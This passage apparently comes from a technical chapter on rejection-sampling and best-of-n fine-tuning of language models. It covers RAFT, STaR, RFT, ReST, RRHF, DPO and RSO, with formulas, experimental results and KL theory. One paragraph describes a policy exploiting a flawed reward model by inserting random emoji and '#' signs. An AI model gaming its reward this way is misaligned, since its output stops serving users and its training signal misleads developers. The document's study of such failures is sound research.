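$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_{y_i\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y_i),\qquad L_t(\theta)=-\sum_{x\in D_t}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^*(x)\mid x\big).$$

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 2,048 prompts in each batch. With 32 answers per prompt ($n=32$), the policy generated 65,536 answers per round and trained on 2,048 of them in two passes. The reward leveled off after 10 to 12 rounds.

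Repeating the process helps because a better policy produces better samples to choose from. Suppose the policy answers a certain prompt well 10 percent of the time and the reward model always scores good answers above bad ones. The best of eight samples is good 57 percent of the time. If training raised the policy's own rate to 57 percent, the best of eight would be good 99.9 percent of the time in the next round. Real training raises the rate only part of the way, because it uses one selected output per prompt and has to fit thousands of prompts at once.

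All the samples in a round come from the policy at the start of that round, so they become slightly out of date as fine-tuning changes the policy. RAFT doesn't correct for this, but a later variant, RAFT++, does, using PPO's importance-sampling ratios and clipping.

### Running the steps separately

The three steps exchange only text and scores. Once the policy's outputs are on disk, the software can unload the policy, load the reward model to score them, and then reload the policy for fine-tuning. With 7-billion-parameter networks, under the assumptions used above for PPO, sampling and scoring need 14 GB each and fine-tuning needs 112 GB, so peak memory is the same as for supervised fine-tuning. A policy-gradient method could also unload its models, but it would have to do so after every small batch, whereas RAFT changes models only a few dozen times in a whole run.

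This separation allows a larger reward model. Dong and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model that predicted human choices with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 75.8 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model. Their hardware could run RAFT with the larger model, but PPO ran out of memory with it, so they used the smaller model for both methods.

Developers can also inspect the selected outputs before training on them. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model mistakenly favored answers containing emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon inserted them at random. The team noticed a sudden drop in the variety of the selected data and cleaned or deleted the affected answers. Developers can also read the samples from a policy-gradient run, but they would have to interrupt the run to remove any.

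### Adding a KL term to the ranking

To keep the policy close to the reference model, RAFT can subtract a KL penalty from each reward before ranking the outputs. The penalty is the same one policy-gradient methods use, $\beta$ times the log ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. RAFT uses the policy from the start of the round to compute this ratio. With $\beta=0.1$, an output with a reward of 2.1 and a log ratio of 5 scores 1.6, while one with a reward of 1.8 and a log ratio of 1 scores 1.7, so RAFT selects the second despite its lower reward. Computing the penalty requires an extra pass of all $n$ outputs through both models.

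This penalty is weaker than the one in PPO. It affects which output the software selects, but it never lowers an output's probability directly. It also does nothing in the first round, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every log ratio is zero.

Dong and colleagues tested $\beta$ at 0, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, with $n=8$. As $\beta$ rose, the policy stayed closer to the reference model and the final reward fell slightly, from 2.143 to 2.087, 2.038 and 2.029. A larger penalty did not make the policy's language more fluent in this experiment. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, stayed between 3.92 and 3.95 on the human-preferred answers.

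### Which samples to keep

RAFT compares outputs only with others for the same prompt. The alternative is to compare them across the whole batch. Suppose prompt A has outputs with rewards of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9, and prompt B has outputs with rewards of 0.2, −0.3, −0.5 and −1.1.

| Rule | Kept from prompt A | Kept from prompt B | Average reward of the kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
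| Best two overall | 2.1, 1.8 | none | 1.95 |
| Everything above 1.0 | 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 | none | 1.80 |

The two global rules produce training data with a higher average reward, but the policy learns nothing about prompt B. Leaving B out would make sense if all its outputs were bad, but scores from a reward model trained on comparisons cannot show this, because their overall level for each prompt is arbitrary. A reward model that scored every output for B 2 points higher would be equally accurate. The threshold of 1.0 would then keep three outputs from B (2.2, 1.7 and 1.5), while the best-per-prompt rule would select the same outputs as before.

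Ranking within prompts always keeps at least one answer per prompt, so if all four answers to prompt B are wrong, the policy trains on a wrong answer. A threshold avoids this when scores mean the same thing for every prompt, as they do with a verifier. Dong and colleagues also note that when scores can be compared across prompts, global ranking uses samples more efficiently because it can work with a single output per prompt.

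Whatever the selection rule, an improvement after training does not prove that the selection worked, because training on a model's own outputs may change it in other ways. Lambert recommends a control run that trains on the same number of outputs chosen at random from the same pool. If training on the selected outputs does no better than training on the random ones, the reward model is not supplying a useful signal.

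### STaR, RFT, ReST and ReST-EM

Several methods share RAFT's cycle but change the filter, the starting point or the number of rounds. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues taught GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In each round, the model attempted every training question once, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the correct answer and used them to fine-tune the original model rather than the previous round's model, to avoid overfitting.

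This kind of filter supplies no training data for questions the model can't solve, so STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, the software adds it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had produced it unaided.

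On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-J scored 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on the answers alone, 68.8 percent after STaR without hints, and 72.5 percent after STaR with hints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hints raised the score only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. With hints, the model had produced usable solutions to just 0.5 percent of the training questions.

Checking only the answer lets bad reasoning through, especially on a five-option test, where a random guess has a one in five chance of being right. Hints may make this worse. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning in preliminary experiments. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, adds that such training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and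 its accuracy.

One can sample more solutions instead of giving hints. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call their version rejection sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem. A program discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic. It kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. Yuan and colleagues then trained the pretrained model once on the human-written and selected solutions together.

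| Model | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RFT | Correct solutions per 100 samples | Distinct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model, at 33B parameters, produced the most correct solutions but did not improve when fine-tuned on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the model had largely memorized the human solutions and kept repeating them. Training on every correct solution, including duplicates, gave similar accuracy to training on only the distinct ones and took much longer. Both results suggest that the number of different solutions matters more than the number of examples.

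Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, fine-tune several times on each set of samples. In the Grow step, the policy generates many translations of each source sentence, which are added to the human translations. Several Improve steps then fine-tune on the examples in this pool that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Because each higher threshold leaves fewer examples, each Improve step continues from the previous policy with a lower learning rate. RAFT resembles ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a cutoff that adapts to the current rewards.

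For German-to-English translation, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on the unfiltered pool raised this to 71.9, and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, so most of the gain came from selection. A second Grow step, with three Improve steps, raised it to 83.1. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more elaborate losses from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of samples, but the plain likelihood loss raised the reward most.

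Singh and colleagues adapted ReST to problems with checkable answers and called the result ReST-EM, after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics. When the reward is 1 or 0, every threshold between the two selects the same samples, so raising the threshold has no effect. ReST-EM leaves out the human solutions and starts each round of fine-tuning from the base model. It uses at most ten correct solutions per problem to keep easy problems from dominating the data.

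Singh and colleagues also compared training Google's PaLM 2 on human-written and model-written solutions to the same 5,000 or so competition mathematics problems, with one solution per problem. The model did better after training on its own solutions than on the human ones. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own, which is one of the advantages selected samples have over ordinary SFT data.

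| | Filter | Each round starts from | Human answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Highest reward for each prompt | Previous policy | No |
| STaR | Correct answer, with hints after failures | Original model | No |
| RFT | Correct answer and distinct equations | Pretrained model, one round only | Yes |
| ReST | Reward above a rising threshold | Previous policy | Yes |
| ReST-EM | Correct answer, at most ten per problem | Original model | No |

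### Choosing the number of samples

Drawing more samples per prompt improves the best one, but with diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that the expected gain from choosing the best of $n$ samples grows no faster than the square root of $\log n$, if the reward is bounded. Going from 8 samples to 32 raises this limit by only 29 percent. Their experiments show a similar pattern.

| Samples per prompt | Final reward | Rounds until the reward leveled off | Training time |
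|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.180 | 15–18 | 5.0 hours |
| 16 | 2.251 | 10–12 | 6.05 hours |
| 32 | 2.329 | 10–12 | 7.05 hours |

The rewards come from runs at a temperature of 0.85 and the times from runs at 1.0. The starting model scored 0.772, so training with 8 samples gave about 90 percent of the gain from training with 32. Human judges preferred the model trained with 32 samples on 40 prompts and the model trained with 8 on 24, with 36 ties. This agrees with the rewards, but a difference of this size on 100 prompts could be chance.

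Quadrupling the samples added only 41 percent to the running time, partly because training needed fewer rounds and the answers were short, at no more than 128 tokens. For answers of thousands of tokens, where generation takes most of the time, the running time would grow closer to proportionally with $n$.

RFT also shows diminishing returns. For the 7B model, the number of distinct solutions per problem rose from 1.17 with one sample to 2.20 with 12 and 5.25 with 100. Training with three samples improved on SFT by about 2 points, and with 100 by nearly 6.

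Adding samples from other models can help more than drawing more samples from one model. When Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on solutions pooled from four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, it reached 49.3 percent accuracy, compared with 41.7 percent when trained on its own solutions. Dong and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B on answers that LLaMA-7B had generated during RAFT, and it reached a reward of 0.739, compared with 0.210 when trained on its own answers. In such cases, part of the gain comes from distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's skill to a weaker one, rather than from self-improvement.

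### Temperature

A higher temperature makes the samples more varied but worse on average. With $n = 8$ samples, the final reward in RAFT was 2.198 at a temperature of 0.7, 2.180 at 0.85 and 2.143 at 1.0. The model trained at 1.0 wrote the most varied answers, and raising $n$ to 32 increased its reward to 2.294, higher than at any of the three temperatures with eight samples. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger $n$.

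Results with answer checks are more mixed. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of using hints consistently produced worse models, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Yet RFT and ReST-EM both worked well at 0.7. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a much weaker reasoner than the models in those projects, so a larger share of its correct answers were probably lucky. For the 33B model in RFT, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions from 2.78 to 4.77, while correct ones fell only from 88.7 to 82.4. Higher temperatures thus seem safest when the model is strong enough, or the filter strict enough, to keep bad reasoning out of the training data.

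### Number of rounds and starting checkpoint

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on two datasets. On MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems for training, most of the improvement came in the first round, but accuracy still rose to 41 percent after the second and 41.9 percent after the third. On APPS, a programming dataset with 2,342 training problems, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and test performance fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, which points to overfitting.

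Singh and colleagues also ran a single round on MATH with three times as many samples, to test whether repetition itself was useful. The resulting model reached 40.3 percent, 1.6 points less than after three ordinary rounds. This suggests that fresh samples from an improved model help slightly more than extra samples from the original one. But the difference is small, and they lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure random variation.

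RAFT ran for 10 to 18 rounds without a similar decline, but its rounds are much smaller. Eighteen batches of 2,048 prompts cover less than half of the 82,147 available, whereas ReST-EM reuses the same few thousand problems in every round. The number of times training revisits a prompt is therefore a better guide to overfitting than the number of rounds.

Relying on a learned reward also limits the method. In the translation experiments, the reward kept rising with more Grow steps, but human raters gave the best scores to models trained with only one Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. They suggest collecting new human judgements between Grow steps.

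Restarting each round from the original model limits how far the policy can drift. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model on APPS, using a version of PaLM 2 for code. The two methods gave similar results on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. This is one experiment with one model. A drawback of restarting is that each round has to reteach the model everything it learned in earlier rounds, which requires a large enough set of selected samples.

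### RRHF: learning from the whole ranking

All these methods throw away most of what they generate, so the policy does not learn directly what was wrong with the discarded outputs. Three of the researchers behind RFT had earlier proposed a way to use them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, add a ranking loss to fine-tuning on the best output. The policy's own score for an output is its average log-probability per token:

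$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),\qquad L=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

The sum covers every pair in which output $j$ has a higher reward than output $i$. If the better output has an average log-probability of −1.2 and the worse one −0.9, the pair contributes 0.3 to the loss, and training raises the first value and lowers the second. Once the better output has the higher average log-probability, the pair contributes nothing. The size of the reward difference has no effect, so RRHF, like RAFT, is insensitive to the scale of the reward.

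RRHF can collect all its outputs before training, including answers written by humans or other models. Only the model being trained then needs to be in memory during training. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, sampling and training each took four to six hours on eight GPUs, while a version that sampled during training took about 30 hours.

After training with RRHF, Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, reached an average reward of −0.96. Before this training, the best of four Alpaca samples scored −0.97. A single sample from the trained model therefore scored about as well as the best of four from the original, so Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a "best-of-n learner". They also report that the ranking loss is necessary, but because the result is so close to best-of-four, it is unclear how much the lower-ranked outputs contribute beyond identifying the best.

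### DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of outputs and removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same KL-penalized objective that RLHF uses. In symbols, the exact solution described earlier is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

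where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy. With $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log ratio of an output, the loss is

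$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ times the log ratio acts as an implicit reward, so the policy is its own reward model. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred output $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected output $y_l$. Its weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, that $y_l$ is preferred to $y_w$. At the start of training all log ratios are zero, so the weight is 0.5. If $\beta=0.1$ and the log ratios are 4 for the preferred output and −6 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards differ by 1.0 and the weight falls to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

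Log ratios of −6 and −16 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on their difference. The preferred output would then be about 400 times less likely than under the reference model. DPO can therefore lower its loss while the preferred outputs become less likely, as long as the probabilities of the rejected ones fall by a larger factor. By contrast, fine-tuning on the best sample lowers its loss only if the selected outputs become more likely on average.

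In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of human comparisons and needs neither sampling nor scoring. This saves compute, but the policy never receives feedback on its current outputs. The compared outputs may come from a different model, in which case Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred outputs to bring it closer to the source of the data.

### RSO and RS-DPO: building pairs from scored samples

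A reward model can supply pairs from the policy's own samples. Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2024, returns to the statistical meaning of rejection sampling. Its aim is to draw samples from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the DPO derivation. The probability of an output under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. One can therefore sample from the reference model and accept each output with probability

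$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the samples. With $\beta=0.5$, the acceptance probabilities for the four outputs of prompt A are 100, 55, 30 and 9 percent. A very small $\beta$ leaves only the best output, as in RAFT, and a very large one accepts nearly everything. The reward model then labels pairs of accepted outputs, and the policy trains on them with a preference loss such as DPO's.

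RS-DPO, another method from 2024, samples several outputs per prompt and keeps each pair whose rewards differ by more than a chosen amount. With a minimum gap of 0.75, prompt A supplies two pairs (2.1 with 0.9, and 1.8 with 0.9), and so does prompt B (0.2 with −1.1, and −0.3 with −1.1). Prompt B's low scores do not exclude it, because the rule uses differences within a prompt. The minimum gap also removes doubtful comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring output only 57 percent of the time when the gap is 0.3, compared with 79 percent when it is 1.3.

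### What the rejected samples cost and add

The methods can be compared by what they learn from each prompt and what a training step requires. The memory figures again assume networks of 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Outputs per example | Training memory | Needs sampling and a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | The best of $n$ outputs | 1 | 112 GB | Yes |
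| RRHF | The order of all $n$ outputs | $n$ | 112 GB | Yes, unless it uses existing ranked answers |
| DPO | A human choice between two outputs | 2 | 126 GB | No |
| RSO and RS-DPO | The order within selected pairs | 2 | 126 GB | Yes |

The extra 14 GB for DPO, RSO and RS-DPO holds the reference model. Since the pairs do not change during training, the software can compute the reference probabilities in advance and reduce memory use to 112 GB. Processing more outputs per example takes more computation, but no additional generation, because the outputs already exist.

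Knowing which of four outputs is best provides at most 2 bits of information, while knowing their full ranking provides up to 4.6. The extra information is less reliable, however, because a full ranking includes close comparisons that the reward model often gets wrong. RS-DPO discards these comparisons, whereas RRHF treats a nearly tied pair the same as one with a clear winner.

Failed samples can also train a separate model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, describes V-STaR, which extends STaR by training a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. With Llama 2 models, V-STaR improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percent on mathematics and programming benchmarks. The verifier chooses among several new solutions, so unlike RRHF or DPO, V-STaR needs extra sampling every time someone uses the model.

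## What theory says about selection and policy gradients

Fine-tuning on the best of $n$ samples moves the policy towards the distribution of outputs that best-of-$n$ sampling would return. This distribution has a simple formula, which shows how far one round of training can move the policy and how much reward it can add. The formula also allows a direct comparison with policy gradients. When rewards are 1 or 0, the two methods can take the same first step.

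### The best-of-n distribution

Take a single prompt, and suppose that no two outputs have the same reward. Let $u(y)$ be the reward quantile of output $y$, the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$. All $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $u(y)^n$. They all score strictly lower with probability $(u(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^n$. The difference is the probability that $y$ is the best of the $n$ samples:

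$$\pi_n(y)=u(y)^n-\big(u(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^n\approx n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The approximation is close when each output is improbable, as most answers longer than a few words are. Best-of-n sampling then multiplies an output's probability by about $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the output's percentile rank as a fraction. With $n=4$, the best output becomes four times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely, and a median output half as likely. Outputs below the 63rd percentile become less likely.

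The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of this factor. The quantile of the selected output is the largest of $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that largest number is $-1/n$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log n+(n-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac1n\Big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The win rate is the probability that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the reference model. The fresh sample and the $n$ original candidates are all equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the selected output wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

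| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound, as is the win-rate formula. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at $n=64$ and keeps growing with $n$.

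The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest output. With 16 samples and no output likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers, but it overstates the divergence for multiple-choice questions and for policies that put nearly all their probability on one answer. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimate based on the selected output's probability under the reference model. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random simulations, but they have not proved it.

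### How much reward selection can add

Dong and colleagues' limit on the gain from more samples, which grows with the square root of $\log n$, has a short derivation. Shift the rewards so that their mean under the reference model is zero, and suppose that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i r_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i r_i}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t r_i}\big]\;\le\;n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

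The middle step replaces the largest of $n$ positive numbers with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives an upper limit of $(\log n)/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Bounded rewards satisfy the assumption, with $\sigma$ equal to half their range. Rewards with heavier tails can grow faster.

A similar limit applies to every policy, however it was trained. The gain in average reward is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reaches this limit. Best-of-n sampling gains 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 standard deviations for 4, 16 and 64 samples, which is 91 to 93 percent of the maximum at the distances in the table. In this idealized case, a perfect policy-gradient method could gain only slightly more at the same distance.

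Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that as outputs grow very long, best-of-n with $n=e^{\Delta}$ approaches the highest-reward policy within a KL distance of $\Delta$ of the original model. Their proof assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the result makes the good practical record of best-of-n less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

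Best-of-n is also exactly optimal for a different reward. Writing the factor $u^{n-1}$ as $\exp((n-1)\log u)$ gives the same form as the RLHF solution, with reward $\log u$ and KL coefficient $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *BOND* that the number of samples sets the strength of the KL penalty, with $n=4$ corresponding to $\beta=0.33$ and $n=16$ to $\beta=0.067$. They also conclude that the logarithm makes avoiding bad outputs more important than finding excellent ones, since moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises the reward by 0.69, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it by 0.11. They conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit than the raw reward.

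### Repeated rounds

Suppose training reproduces the best-of-$n$ distribution perfectly, and the next round again takes the best of $n$ samples. Each of those samples is as good as the best of $n$ original ones, so the best of them is as good as the best of $n^2$ original ones. After $M$ rounds, the policy matches best-of-$n^M$ sampling from the original policy. Three rounds with 4 samples each are therefore equivalent to one round with 64, but use 12 samples per prompt instead of 64.

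By this calculation, ten rounds of RAFT with 32 samples would match the best of about $10^{15}$ samples, with a KL divergence of roughly 34 nats from the initial model. Real runs fall far short of that because the model learns only part of its target in each round. Even with perfect learning, returns would diminish, because each round adds $\log n$ to the KL divergence, apart from a correction that never exceeds 1, while the limit on the reward grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

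### When selection and REINFORCE take the same step

When a verifier gives rewards of 1 or 0, REINFORCE without a baseline ignores wrong answers and weights all correct ones equally. A single fine-tuning step on all the correct answers in a fresh batch does the same. The two updates are identical if the fine-tuning step divides the summed gradient by the number of samples drawn. Dividing by the number of correct answers instead changes only the size of the batch's update.

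The result changes if each prompt contributes one correct answer, however many the policy found. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Then

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ is correct}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average fine-tuning gradient for one randomly chosen correct answer. This rule therefore raises the logarithm of the success rate, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* It multiplies each prompt's REINFORCE gradient by $1/p$, which is 2 when the success rate $p$ is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05.

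These figures assume the software keeps sampling until it finds a correct answer. With a fixed number $n$ of samples per prompt, it skips prompts on which every attempt failed, and the multiplier falls to $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$. Davis and Recht also derived the objective that GRPO optimizes, which is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for large groups.

| Rule | Multiplier at $p=0.5$ | Multiplier at $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
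| All correct answers (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 |
| One correct answer, from 4 samples | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| One correct answer, from 16 samples | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| One correct answer, sampling until success | 2 | 20 |
| GRPO with a large group | 2 | 4.6 |

The multiplier can reverse which prompts improve faster. If a single logit controls the success rate $p$ on each prompt, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$. Under REINFORCE, the gradient is therefore 0.25 for the easier prompt ($p = 0.5$) and 0.0475 for the harder one ($p = 0.05$). Under the log objective, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.95. Raising the success rate from 5 to 10 percent on one prompt increases the log objective as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent on another, because both changes double the rate.

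Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one objective to another, because a flexible enough model would reach 100 percent success under each. The choice matters more when training stops early or the model cannot solve every prompt. Giving hard prompts extra weight also has a drawback if the verifier checks only the final answer. Suppose that 2 percent of all outputs reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. These outputs make up 4 percent of the correct ones when the success rate is 50 percent, but 40 percent when it is 5 percent.

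The first step of RAFT with a reward model is also, on average, a REINFORCE step, with the rank weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ in place of the reward. All these results concern averages over many samples. Individual selection updates lack the noise reduction that a baseline provides.

### What happens after the first step

Fine-tuning usually takes many steps on the same samples, and only the first step is a policy gradient update. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, argues that this is not a defect, because the later steps move the model toward a fixed target, the old policy restricted to its successes, and the old samples are the right data for learning that target.

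At each decision, this target guarantees a relative improvement equal to the variance of the available options' success rates divided by the square of their mean. If the policy chooses a whole answer in one decision and a verifier marks it right or wrong, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current success rate, and the relative improvement is $(1-p)/p$. The success rate then rises from $p$ to 1 in a single round if the policy learns the target exactly.

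When outcomes are partly random, imitating successes can improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the old policy picks them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible improvement. Exact imitation never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, it is because it hardly changes the policy. Russo shows that exact imitation solves a constrained optimization problem like the one behind TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. The constraint limits the average squared relative change in probabilities, which strongly discourages moves towards options that the old policy rarely chose.

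Reusing samples can speed up learning. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a version of REINFORCE that draws new samples only after every $S$ updates. It is ordinary REINFORCE when $S=1$, and when $S$ is large it resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that it weights samples instead of filtering them. They proved that it reaches the best policy for any fixed $S$ if the learning rate is small enough. Once the policy is close to the best one, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates, whatever the value of $S$.

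The difference appears when the best output starts out rare. Suppose three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. An on-policy gradient changes each output's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the second output's logit grows faster than the first's, and the second output soon displaces the first. Weighting a frozen set of samples by reward instead gives target probabilities of about 0.03, 0.18 and 0.79. The best output's probability nearly triples, and it keeps growing relative to the other two in every later round.

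In a simulation with such rewards and 10 or 100 possible outputs, ordinary REINFORCE stalled for a long time at the level of the second-best output, 0.3 below the maximum. With $S=512$, the policy kept improving and came close to the maximum. But Wang and colleagues assume unlimited samples and a separate parameter for each output. A real batch would usually not contain an output with a probability of one in a thousand, and then reuse could not raise that output's probability.

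### Forward and reverse KL

Two methods with the same target can still produce different policies, because a neural network cannot match the target exactly and the methods penalize errors differently. Supervised fine-tuning on selected samples minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is an average over the target's outputs. It therefore heavily penalizes a policy that gives little probability to anything the target produces.

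Policy gradients with a KL penalty minimize a reverse divergence. Substituting the exact solution $\pi^*$ into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\text{constant}.$$

Here the average is over the policy's own outputs, so it penalizes the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, but only slightly for leaving out some of what the target produces.

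For example, suppose the target gives 49.5 percent each to two good answers and 1 percent to a bad one. The policy can only spread probability evenly over all three answers, or put 98 percent on one good answer and 1 percent on each of the others.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all three answers | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated on one good answer | 1.59 | 0.63 |

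Forward KL is lower for the even spread, even though that policy gives the bad answer a third of the time. The concentrated policy almost never gives the bad answer and has the lower reverse KL, but it has nearly lost one of the good answers. By this reasoning, imitation should preserve more variety and policy gradients should reach a higher reward. This prediction holds only for the loss, since a selection rule that keeps one output in 32 also removes variety.

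BOND (best-of-N distillation) combines the two divergences. Its loss is a weighted sum of supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples and a policy gradient whose reward depends on the output's quantile. BOND estimates the quantile by comparing the output with other samples for the same prompt.

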